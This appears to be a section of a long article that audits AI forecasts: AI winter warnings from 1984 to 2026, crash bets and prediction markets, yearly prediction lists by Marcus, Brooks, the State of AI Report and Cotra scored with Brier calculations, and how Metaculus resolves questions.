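| Exhaustive? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and panelists could answer "never" |
| Date and resolver fixed? | Dates, no resolver | Dates, some chosen by Armstrong, no resolver | Dates, no resolver |
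| Probabilities? | None | Few | Yes, 50% and 90% years |
| Resolution rate | 6 of 7, all false | 15 of 15 due by 2012, all false | 4 of 6, all false |

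## Predictions of AI winters

Most of the famous failed predictions expected too much of AI, while people who predict an "AI winter" expect a collapse. Fortune (2025) describes an AI winter as the stage in past hype cycles when "enthusiasm waned and investment dried up". Interest and money don't always fall together, so a forecaster has to decide whether a fall in one is enough to count as a winter. *The prospect of an AI winter* (2023), a post on the EA Forum, requires a fall in both funding and excitement.

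### The two winters

The same post gives the traditional dates of the two past winters as 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. It links the first to the Lighthill report, a harsh review of AI research for the British government, but gives researchers' failure to deliver what they had promised as the deeper cause. Before the second, companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules, but these failed to scale. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from about 2019, gives more weight to cheap personal computers, which destroyed the market for the expensive machines that ran most AI software.

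The dates of AI winters are less exact than they seem. According to Wikipedia's article *AI winter*, mainstream research on perceptrons, an early type of neural network, ended abruptly in 1969, and major funding for such work remained hard to find until the early 1980s. The winter for neural network research therefore overlapped with the boom in expert systems. Anyone predicting a winter also has to specify which part of the field it will affect.

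### A worst case for 1989

The term was already in use in 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on the "dark ages" of AI. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, published the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case set "five years from now", which means 1989:

- The Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme, collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail.
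- Japan's "fifth generation" computer project goes nowhere, and the Japanese government gets out of computing.
- Every AI startup fails, and large companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest.
- Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers rename their projects.

Drew McDermott's AI winter scenario has a date and several signs that an observer could check, which is more than most later warnings offer. But he raised it so that researchers would take steps to prevent it, not as a prediction, and he thought neither this scenario "nor even a milder version of it" was very likely.

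The worst case Drew McDermott described did not happen, since Japan's project ran until 1992 and some AI companies survived. A milder version did, as funding fell and the market for AI computers collapsed. A grader who treats the panel as a warning would call it prescient, but one who scores what McDermott said he believed would mark him wrong. One of the signs he described was already present at the panel, where an audience member from a Fortune 50 company said that his group was trying to drop the term "AI".

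Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made the most specific forecast. He correctly predicted a shakeout among makers of AI computers and expert-system companies. He also expected government funding to hold up, and put the chances of DARPA repeating its 1970s retreat from speech research at "nil". DARPA cut its AI spending sharply a few years later.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was the most pessimistic. He said, without giving a date, that doomsday was coming because large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had little training. He expected the groups to disappoint and company presidents to complain to senior defence officials. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted this explanation, arguing that disappointed customers would become better informed instead of walking away. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State thought there might be an "AI dusk", with a smaller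 and less fragile bubble.

### Warnings without dates

Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published a widely read post in May 2018, which VentureBeat reprinted as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018). He wrote that a winter was "almost certain" to come at some point, "perhaps sooner rather than later", though nobody could tell precisely when. His evidence was that prominent researchers were tweeting less, that bigger image classifiers were barely better than smaller ones, and that self-driving cars were struggling. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) cited him alongside carmakers' increasingly doubtful launch dates.

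The following month, Piekniewski (2018) came closer to a measure of AI winters in *AI winter addendum*. He wrote that a winter comes when returns fall short of what investors expect, and that it becomes official only long after seed funding has dried up. He also wrote that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. Taken literally, ten deaths would leave about one in a thousand of those investors. In fact, self-driving companies raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above their yearly average for the previous decade.

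By October 2018, Piekniewski was correcting readers who thought he had predicted a decline in hype. *AI winter* (Piekniewski, 2018) explained that hype is a lagging indicator and that the bubble would take "a while" to deflate. This may be true, but it means that growing enthusiasm can never count against the prediction. To his credit, he reviewed his own claims in public. When OpenAI solved a video game that he had just listed as unsolved, he added a note within days.

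Similar doubts circulated in the press around the start of 2020. At a major AI conference in December 2019, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that deep learning had quickly solved some old problems but did not seem well suited to many that remained. The opinion site Mind Matters (2019) introduced this remark by writing that researchers had admitted "the end is near". The quoted remark described the limits of a technique and contained no forecast about funding. In September 2021, *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* (Vanian, 2021) reported that the winter had not arrived.

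The most careful forecast from that period is *Another AI winter*, published on the blog Bayesian Investor on 22 December 2019. It gave a 10% chance that AI overall would clearly decline over about the next five years, a 40% chance that it clearly would not, and a 50% chance that the answer would be ambiguous. Few forecasters estimate how likely their question is to have no clear answer. By the end of 2024 the answer was a clear no, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.62, slightly better than the 0.67 for giving all three answers equal probability. An ambiguous result would have given it 0.42.

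### Did Marcus predict a winter?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a leading critic of deep learning, wrote in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". He argued that larger models were starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. People often cite the essay as a failed prediction, but he gave no threshold, date or probability.

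He did not forecast a collapse in funding either. The closest he came was saying that tens of billions of dollars could turn out to be wasted if scaling failed to produce safe self-driving cars. He also wrote that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years, because researchers were starting to combine neural networks with the older method of manipulating symbols by explicit rules.

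If the "wall" meant that language models would soon stop improving at reasoning, Marcus's essay was wrong, because models now complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. But in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. He later told Communications of the ACM that the original essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. On that reading, the essay would be wrong only if scaling alone produced AGI.

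The word "alone" is also open to interpretation. Marcus counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a traditional search method. By that standard, a grader could also count a language model that writes and runs code as a hybrid, and give Marcus credit. His yearly lists of predictions are easier to grade.

| Warning | Date | Measure | Probability | Afterwards |
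|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew McDermott's worst case, 1984 | 1989 | Several signs | Not "very likely" | A milder version happened |
| Schank, 1984 | None | Support from companies and the Pentagon | None | Funding retreated |
| Piekniewski, 2018 | None | Seed funding, loosely | "Almost certain" | No winter so far |
| Mind Matters, 2019 | "Near" | None | None | No winter so far |
| *Another AI winter*, 2019 | About five years | None | 10% yes, 40% no | Clear no |
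| Marcus, 2022 | None | Four weak points, no threshold | "May" | Models kept improving |

### Putting a number on a winter

*The prospect of an AI winter* gives a 5% chance that annual global investment in AI will fall by at least half by 2030. The forecast has a date, a measure and a probability, but it does not specify whose investment figures to use. One reader put the chance at over 30% on the same definition, and added that people would think it unfair to call such a fall an AI winter. The dot-com crash would probably have qualified as an "internet winter", although internet use kept growing.

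Three weeks after Piekniewski's post, Anthony (2018) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the level of an "AI winter index" at the end of 2021. They expected −0.632, and the question resolved at −0.5 in February 2022. An index gives a definite result, but readers cannot tell from −0.5 whether there was a winter unless the author also sets a cutoff.

The clearest example is a bet made in May 2025. Remmelt, who expected a crash, first asked other forum users how to define one. In *If there turns out not to be an AI crash*, he mentioned a guess of 40% for that year, and said he would lower it once there were precise criteria. The resulting terms appear in Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. A crash by the end of 2026 required at least two of the following:

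- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt put his chance of winning at about a quarter, although the bet covered a year more than his 40% guess did. Abramovitch put Remmelt's chance at about 4%. Their stakes, $5,000 against $25,000, implied a 16.7% chance. In later comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt lowered his estimate to one in eight. Early in 2026 another commenter pointed out that Remmelt could no longer win, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned more than the thresholds for both years. Abramovitch asked for his money. Under the short Brier formula, Remmelt's original forecast scores 0.0625 and Abramovitch's 0.0016.

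However, the crash Remmelt considered most likely would not have won him the bet. He thought a crash would most plausibly hit investment, while customers largely kept paying for subscriptions. He had suggested measures of investment, but Abramovitch wanted to avoid anything that interest rates or tariffs could move, so they compromised on revenue.

Traders on Manifold have defined a "bubble" popping instead, mostly by share prices.

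| Market | What counts | Deadline | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* | A fund of seven big technology shares falls 35% within 10 trading days | Several | 20% for the end of 2026, in May 2026 |
| Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* | The same seven shares fall 20% from their peak, or the Nasdaq-100 falls 15% and the press blames AI | End of 2026 | 25% in March 2026 |
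| Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* | Three AI shares fall 30% for three months, or venture funding falls for two quarters, and three news outlets call it a crash | End of 2027 | 39% in April 2026 |

Only the 35% market resolves without relying on press reports or the resolver's judgement. Its options for December 2025 and March 2026 both resolved "no". Its creator first proposed a smaller fall, but traders objected that a 20% drop would only return shares to their level of three months earlier. One trader also pointed out that shares could halve over several months without triggering the rule, as might well happen in a long slump.

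Other markets use the word "winter" but measure something else. Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* requires deliberate action to pause AI and an apparent halt in capabilities for at least 12 months. The market stood at 24% in September 2025, and its creator says the verdict will "necessarily be subjective". Two other markets, listed on Manifold's *Which of the following AI pundits will publicly recant the belief*, depend on whether certain researchers claim that a winter has begun. In September 2024 traders gave this a 42% chance of happening before 2028 and 65% before 2030. Whether a researcher has made such a claim is easy to verify, but the claim itself could be wrong.

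### Did a winter begin in November 2026?

Late 2026 is a good test of these definitions because the measures give different results. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported that the S&P 500 had fallen 4.4% and that the Nasdaq had entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10% from its recent high. The Nasdaq fell another 5.28% on Friday 20 November, erasing its gains for the year, according to Digital Journal's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, put the loss for that week at 10%, the steepest since 2020.

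Even this fall is far from meeting the 35% rule, since two such weeks in a row would take only 19% off the index. The 2026 market is harder to judge. These figures make a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 quite possible, but the market's creator also requires Bloomberg, Reuters, CNBC, the *Wall Street Journal* or a similar outlet to attribute the fall to an AI bubble bursting. Croucher's headline uses the word "crash", but he also blames rising interest rates and, for part of Nvidia's 23% drop that week, the resignation of its chief executive. The 2028 market requires the fall to last three months, so a slide that began after the Nasdaq's October record cannot meet the share-price rule before January 2027.

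Revenue shows no sign of an AI winter. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier and over 13 times the threshold in Remmelt's bet. The threshold applies only to data-centre revenue, but that makes up most of Nvidia's total.

Funding had not collapsed either. Anthropic completed the largest stock market debut ever in the same week that the Nasdaq fell 10%. Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* reported on 24 November that large investors had not given up on AI. But AI funding now depends more on lenders. Croucher cites the European Central Bank's finding that most of the giant American cloud companies spent more on AI this year than their operations generated in cash. If lenders lose confidence, investment could fall quickly, and the 5% forecast for 2030 would look too low.

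Benchmarks and share prices point in opposite directions. METR's time horizons were still growing quickly in November, which would be hard to reconcile with a winter in research, although models could keep improving for some time after investors stopped funding new ones.

Publication counts are too slow to help identify an AI winter. Metaculus (2019) asked how many AI papers would appear on the preprint server arXiv in 2019, and its forecasters' median of 27,360 was close to the actual count of 27,050. The question's resolution date was March 2021, more than a year after the period it covered. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) counted 10,808 papers from July to September 2020, an annual rate of about 43,000. The two counts may cover different categories, but they show no sign of the winter people had feared. The measure is also weaker now that AI can help write papers, because the count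 could rise while researchers lose interest.

The fall in share prices in November 2026 was not an AI winter by the definition at the start of this section. Past winters each lasted about six years, so it is too early to rule out that the fall was the start of one.

### Why an undated warning cannot fail

No number of years without an AI winter can disprove a prediction that one will come "at some point." Piekniewski's sentence from 2018 would be true even if a winter began in 2040. In his October post, he mocked people who would claim, once the bubble burst, to have been warning about a winter all along, but his own wording would let him make the same claim after any winter, however late.

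Predicting that an AI winter is "almost certain at some point" requires no insight into the state of AI. Two winters have begun in the 70 years since AI became a field in 1956. If they keep starting at that average rate, the chance of at least one is about 25% in the next 10 years, 77% in the next 50 and 94% in the next 100. These figures are rough because the rate is based on only two events. A forecaster would need insight to justify a probability much higher or lower than 25% for the next ten years.

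Some people who warn of an AI winter want to prevent one, as Drew McDermott did. A warning may prevent a winter by leading researchers to moderate their promises, and marking it false would then be unfair. But anyone whose warning was simply wrong could use the same defence, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning.

A grader can still impose a deadline, for example by reading "sooner rather than later" as within five years. Piekniewski's prediction would then have failed in May 2023, but he could reasonably object that he never agreed to five years. It is better to ask the forecaster for a date in advance, as other forum users did with Remmelt.

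| Audit question | 1984 worst case | Piekniewski and Marcus | The 2025 bet | Manifold's 35% market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive? | No, it shades into milder versions | No, "winter" and "wall" have no threshold | Yes | Yes, for each date |
| Exhaustive? | No | No | Yes | Yes, for each date |
| Date and resolver fixed? | 1989, no resolver | Neither | End of 2026, by published revenue | Yes, by closing prices |
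| Probabilities? | Words only | Words only | Yes, 4% and about 25% | Yes, as prices |
| Resolution rate | 1 of 1, false as worded | Undefined | 1 of 1, no crash | 2 of 2 by March 2026, both "no" |

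## Yearly prediction lists: Gary Marcus, Rodney Brooks and the State of AI Report

Predictions published in yearly lists can be checked within months, unlike undated warnings of an AI winter. Gary Marcus, whose 2022 essay on deep learning set no deadline, has since published such lists. The roboticist Rodney Brooks began a longer-running one in 2018, and the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions. In all three cases, the forecasters grade their own predictions and give no probabilities. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, gave probabilities in her list for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), so a grader can calculate a Brier score for it.

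### Marcus's seven out of seven

Marcus posted seven predictions on Twitter in March 2024, when more than two months of the year had already gone:

- seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4
- "no massive advance", with a note in brackets that GPT-5 would be missing or "disappointing"
- price wars
- hardly any "moat", meaning an advantage that competitors can't easily copy
- no robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models make up
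- modest lasting corporate adoption
- modest profits, split seven to ten ways

At the start of 2025 Marcus judged all seven predictions "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for OpenAI's o3 model, which the company had announced but not released. In the same review he admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round. He also gave himself only partial credit for predicting a year of disillusionment with AI. Neither prediction was in the March post, so neither affects the score of seven out of seven.

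Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, to critique his score. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described 2024 better. He gave each prediction between 0 and 1 point, for a total of 3.25 out of 7. He thought a total of 4 would also be reasonable, but 5 would be a serious stretch.

| Prediction | Opposite | Habryka's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten GPT-4-level models | Fewer than seven or more than ten | 0.35, because he counted over 20 |
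| No massive advance | A massive advance | 0, because of reasoning models such as o1 and o3 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or among the fastest in American history | 0, because companies everywhere were rushing to adopt AI |

Marcus called this uncharitable. He said that only about two such models existed when he made the prediction, and that people were surprised to hear they would become widespread. Another reader said that people around Habryka had expected dozens of such models since mid-2023, so a forecast that seemed bold to Marcus seemed timid to them. The reader added that Marcus would have been right if he had written "at least seven". The prediction is false as worded. If it meant companies rather than models, it was only slightly off, since the models Habryka listed came from 11 companies.

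Marcus has a better case on GPT-5. He said that nearly everyone had expected it soon and that he had made a risky prediction. There is some support for this, since traders on one prediction market in January 2024 put the chance of a release before 2025 at 76%. But he had written "no massive advance" and mentioned GPT-5 only in brackets, so the verdict depends on whether reasoning models were a massive advance. If it depended on GPT-5 alone, OpenAI could have made Marcus wrong by giving that name to a reasoning model. Because he had also written "or disappointing", he could still claim to be right if GPT-5 did appear.

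Marcus replied that trying out AI is different from adopting it. The phrase "modest lasting adoption" could mean adoption that is modest and lasts, or adoption of which only a modest part lasts. Habryka scored his prediction about profits 0.1, partly because the chipmaker Nvidia was making very large profits. Marcus objected that he had never meant chipmakers, and at least one other reader agreed with him.

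The inversion test is good at identifying predictions that would count as correct whatever happened, but it has two weaknesses as a scoring method. It forces a choice between a prediction and its opposite even when the evidence is unclear, and the grader has to invent the opposite. Habryka's opposite of "modest" was an extreme in either direction, which leaves out adoption that was fast but not record-breaking. One reader suggested a precise version of the GPT-5 prediction, that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 through larger-scale training. He thought this would have been clearly correct, but that few people he knew would have disputed it.

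### Sixteen out of seventeen for 2025

For 2025, Marcus made 25 predictions and sorted them by confidence: 17 high, six medium and two low. A year later he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He didn't name the one that failed, so readers can't check his count against their own. He gave no tally for the other eight, which included a prediction that 2025 "could well be" the year when valuations of major AI companies started to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose sharply that year.

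Many of the high-confidence predictions were safe because their opposites were unlikely. For example, Marcus predicted that "copyright lawsuits over generative AI will continue throughout the year", and hardly anyone expected them to stop. In nine of the 17, he predicted that something would "continue", such as unreliable models, light regulation in America or OpenAI's habit of previewing products long before release.

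Other predictions were riskier. Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2025, while Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of that year. Marcus also predicted that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, had chosen for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. This prediction has a number and a deadline. Marcus reports that no system solved more than four of the tasks, and that perhaps none solved any.

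If "high confidence" meant 95%, Marcus's 16 out of 17 is almost exactly what a well-calibrated forecaster would get. If it meant 80%, he should have expected 13 or 14 and was too cautious.

### The 2026 list as the year ends

Marcus published a shorter list for 2026. Most of its predictions don't come due until 31 December, and some have no deadline.

| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
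|---|---|
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | True so far on a demanding definition |
| Humanoid household robots will be "all demo and very little product" | Probably true |
| Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will escalate | Unclear, no measure |
| 2025 will be known as the peak of the bubble | Probably false |
| AI will be an issue in the midterm elections for the first time | True |
| President Trump may eventually distance himself from AI | No deadline |
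| These predictions will be less accurate than last year's | Depends on the rest |

On AGI, Musk had just predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 when Marcus (2026) argued in September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that machines still make things up and can't write prize-worthy novels. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet on both this prediction and the earlier one, which would have required them to agree on a definition, but Musk never answered.

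The election prediction did well. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

The bubble prediction looks weaker. The Nasdaq set its record in October 2026, and Anthropic's stock market debut that November was the largest ever. If a crash has begun, the peak was in 2026. But Marcus wrote that valuations might rise before they fell, and the phrase "will be known as" makes the prediction depend on later opinion, so he could still defend it in 2030. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, he pointed to falling prices, stronger competition and elusive profits as signs that generative AI was starting to fall apart.

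His final prediction, that he would do worse than last year, can make the list impossible to score. Suppose the other six all come true. If a grader marks the last one false, the score is six out of seven, or 86%, which is worse than last year's 94% and makes the prediction true. If the grader marks it true, the score is 100%, which makes it false.

### How Brooks dates his predictions

Brooks, who has worked in AI since 1976 and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, published his predictions on 1 January 2018. They cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. They take three main forms:

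- **No earlier than** a year: the event will not happen before then.
- **By** a year: the event will have happened by then.
- **Not in my lifetime**: the event will not happen before 2050.

Some of Brooks's predictions give both an earliest and a latest date. For example, he expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031.

Each January, Brooks leaves the 2018 wording alone, adds comments and colours the dates he can now judge to show whether they were accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, counted 14 accurate and one too pessimistic. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gives no total but says the predictions held up pretty well and were a little too optimistic overall. The tables contain 43 predictions with 53 dates, and he had marked 27 of the dates by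 January 2026. Three of the 27 were not yet due, including a "not in my lifetime" for the Hyperloop, a proposed transport system of capsules in tubes. He judged that prediction 26 years early, after the last company working on the Hyperloop closed.

### What one-sided dates do

Of Brooks's 53 dates, 36 are "no earlier than" and six are "not in my lifetime". Both kinds of prediction fail only if the event happens too soon, so Brooks is right even if it happens decades later or never. Deadlines have the opposite bias, but he set only ten of them.

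Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in any given year.

| Claim | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| It won't happen in the next 2 years | 90% |
| It won't happen in the next 5 years | 77% |
| It won't happen in the next 10 years | 60% |
| It will happen within 10 years | 40% |
| It will happen, but only in years 6 to 10 | 17% |

A forecaster who knows only that new technology tends to be slow can do well by choosing an early enough "no earlier than" date. Predicting a window, with both an earliest and a latest date, is far riskier and more informative. Scoring the two dates separately, as Brooks does, can give credit when only one is right.

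Brooks's latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), shows the effect. In August 2026, he judged seven more dates before they arrived. Six were "no earlier than" dates in 2027 or 2028, and all of them look safe. For instance, he had said electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and they were under 8.5% in 2025. The seventh was a deadline, weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026. It will be missed because one company is still building new vehicles and the other has paused its flights for two years. His other clear misses include two more arrival dates. He expected a second company to launch people into orbit by 2022, which Boeing did in 2024, and he expected conversational agents with long-term memory in 2025.

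Brooks can fairly reply that his dates looked pessimistic in 2018. His scorecards reproduce 20 predictions about self-driving cars, mostly by industry executives, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025. Brooks says none has come true. Saying that something won't happen for ten years is informative when the people building it promise it in three. But his "no earlier than" format also counts a prediction as correct when its date is much too early. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars, no earlier than 2032, were wildly optimistic, yet he still expects to mark them as not wrong.

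Brooks's hardest verdict concerns his 2018 prediction that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major American city before 2032. By the start of 2025, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, looked and felt like this. Brooks put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. Creating a category after the event to avoid a miss looks bad, but he had written in January 2019 that driverless also meant nobody operating the car remotely. However, Waymo's staff advise the cars instead of steering them, so "too pessimistic" seems the more natural verdict.

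Brooks graded himself more leniently on his prediction that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that next big thing and says he was lucky with the date. At the start of 2023 he had thought it might be neurosymbolic AI, the approach Marcus favours. But Brooks explains that language models are deep neural networks, so a strict grader could say that nothing beyond deep learning has arrived yet.

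### The State of AI Report's 69 forecasts

Each *State of AI Report* makes predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, the new edition sorts them into hits, partials and misses and briefly explains every verdict. The report doesn't edit the wording of its predictions afterwards. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
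|---|---|---|
| Full hits | 33 / 69 | 48% |
| Hits with half credit for partials | (33 + 6.5) / 69 | 57% |
| Clear verdicts | (33 + 23) / 69 | 81% |
| Hits among clear verdicts | 33 / 56 | 59% |

The 48% is the fairest measure of accuracy. The State of AI Report defines a partial as a forecast that got the general direction right but failed a specific condition, such as a threshold that a company approached without crossing, and under rules stated in advance that is a miss. The 81% is more useful for judging how clearly the report words its forecasts, and the latest batch was the worst by that measure. Only five of the ten forecasts from 2025 received a clear verdict, compared with 51 of the 59 before them.

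The State of AI Report found that many of its misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. That didn't happen, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report still counts the prediction as a miss, arguing that a forecast must be capable of being wrong about timing. A "no earlier than" date of the kind Brooks uses would have been correct here, because it would have made the opposite claim, that this wouldn't happen within the year.

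Up to the 2024 edition, the State of AI Report's predictions scored 75% on what AI companies would do and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, counting half credit. Geopolitics and investment had only four forecasts each, so changing one verdict from wrong to right would raise that topic's score by 25 points. The topic counts add up to 57 forecasts, two fewer than the total for those years.

### Ten forecasts with numbers

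In January 2026, Cotra named five tasks she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by 31 December, and five harder ones she was about 80% sure it would not. She expected to get about four out of five right in each group. She reviewed all ten in August in her post *Hurtling through 2026*.

| Area | Task given about 80% | Status in August | Task given about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
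| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film that could pass at a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Write a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Write an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
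| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Planned Obsolescence describes the Pokémon prediction as "falsified" because AI has done the task, but Cotra had given AI an 80% chance of doing it, so the result counts in her favour.

The journal paper prediction is hard to score. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. When Cotra announced that her prediction had been beaten, several people objected that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She concluded that the forecast was ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November strengthens the case that AI can do the mathematics, but it doesn't show that AI can write the paper.

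Under the short Brier formula, the two tasks that AI had clearly done score 0.04 each. If the paper also counts as done, it scores 0.64 and the average rises to 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. Adding the visual novel lowers the average to 0.19. None of these averages is a fair grade, because only successes can be scored early, and most of the forecasts still open in August were ones that would have earned Cotra a good score if AI failed.

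The final score could be much better. If AI manages all five of the easier tasks and none of the harder ones, she scores 0.04. If the paper also counts, she scores 0.10. Four out of five right in each group would give 0.16, the score a well-calibrated forecaster should expect on average from these probabilities.

Cotra also gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. By March this seemed much too low to her, but METR's highest figure for public models in November was 27 hours, on a new set of tasks. Her median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion, which OpenAI and Anthropic alone have almost certainly passed. Planned Obsolescence reports that her revenue forecast for the end of 2025 was also too low, at about $17 billion against an actual $30.5 billion.

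### What ten forecasts can show about calibration

A 20% chance that AI will organise a wedding is the same as an 80% chance that it won't. Cotra's list therefore amounts to ten forecasts at 80%, and a well-calibrated forecaster should get about eight right.

That number would vary a good deal by chance alone. If the ten forecasts are independent, a calibrated forecaster who gives each an 80% chance gets six to ten right 97% of the time. Someone whose "80%" forecasts come true only 60% of the time still gets eight or more right about one time in six. The standard error on ten forecasts is about 13 percentage points, and reducing it to five would take 64 forecasts.

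Cotra's ten forecasts also amount to fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. A system that can make a festival-quality film can almost certainly make a coherent four-minute one, and Cotra later thought she had set those two thresholds too close together. A fast year for AI also makes all ten tasks more likely. She estimated in August that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. If that is right, her 80% and 20% forecasts will both look too low, for the same reason. Ten results could show that a forecaster who got only three right is poor, but they are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from an excellent one.

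### Why a hit rate rewards safe predictions

Marcus's 94% and the State of AI Report's 48% don't give a clear ranking because the two lists differ in difficulty. The State of AI Report says that most of its forecasts are about unlikely events, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Adding 31 predictions as safe as the one about copyright lawsuits could have raised its hit rate from 48% to 64%.

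Probabilities make such padding visible. Readers can dismiss predictions made at 99%, but without probabilities, a near-certainty and a long shot each count as one hit, and readers can't tell whether 48% is a good result. If the authors had given every forecast a 50% probability, they would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. If they had said 90%, the same 33 hits would give a score of 0.43, much worse than guessing.

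The Brier score doesn't remove the advantage of easy questions, since ten correct predictions at 99% would get a near-perfect score of almost zero. Comparing forecasters on the same questions fixes this. Suppose Marcus had said in early 2024 that there was an 80% chance of no GPT-5 that year. He would have scored 0.04, while the traders who gave "no" only 24% that January would have scored 0.58. On the copyright lawsuits, everyone would have scored close to zero, so he would have gained nothing. The comparison would have given Marcus the credit he felt Habryka denied him, but only if he had stated a probability and left out "or disappointing".

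| Audit question | Marcus, 2025 | Brooks, 2018 | *State of AI Report* | Cotra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive? | Not where a word like "modest" decides | Yes, for most | Yes, apart from partials | Yes, AI can do each task or not |
| Exhaustive? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date and resolver fixed? | End of year, Marcus | Dates to 2050, Brooks | Twelve months, the authors | 31 December 2026, Cotra and friends |
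| Probabilities? | Three levels of confidence, no numbers | None | None | Yes, about 80% and 20% |
| Resolution rate | 17 of 17 "high confidence", by his count | All 24 dates due by January 2026, by his marking | 56 of 69 | Undefined until the deadline |

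## How often AI questions on forecasting platforms resolve, and how accurate the forecasts were

Marcus, Brooks and the State of AI Report all graded their own predictions. On a forecasting platform, someone else decides the outcome under rules that forecasters can read before forecasting, and every forecast includes a probability. Some questions still end without a definite answer, and the forecasts on the rest may be inaccurate.

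### One question from proposal to verdict

Facebook uses machine learning to choose the posts in each user's news feed. One Metaculus question was whether Facebook would introduce, before 2026, a feature explaining those choices. The question had a specific event and a deadline, and looked easy to resolve.

Metaculus staff write many of the proposed questions, but any registered user can submit one, and moderators choose the best and edit them for clarity. Every question needs resolution criteria, a closing date after which nobody can forecast, and an expected resolution date. A background section adds context, but the resolution criteria prevail if the two conflict. When a question opens, the platform hides the combined forecast for a while so that the first few guesses don't influence the rest. After that, forecasters can see it and revise their own until the question closes.

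The Facebook question went wrong because its author didn't know that Facebook had introduced such a feature before the question opened. A literal reader could have answered yes on the first day, while someone who thought the question was about a new feature would have considered it still open. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous, so nobody received a score. Under the platform's current definitions, "annulled" would fit better, because the facts were clear and the question was flawed, but Metaculus didn't introduce that label until April 2023.

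Metaculus forecasters who think a question was resolved wrongly can tag the administrators in the comments, and the administrators can change the resolution. Anyone who complains about unclear criteria only after the question has closed must meet a higher standard of evidence. The people who resolve a question therefore usually judge complaints about the resolution too. The exceptions are the few important questions with their own named judges, whom Metaculus may replace if they are unavailable.

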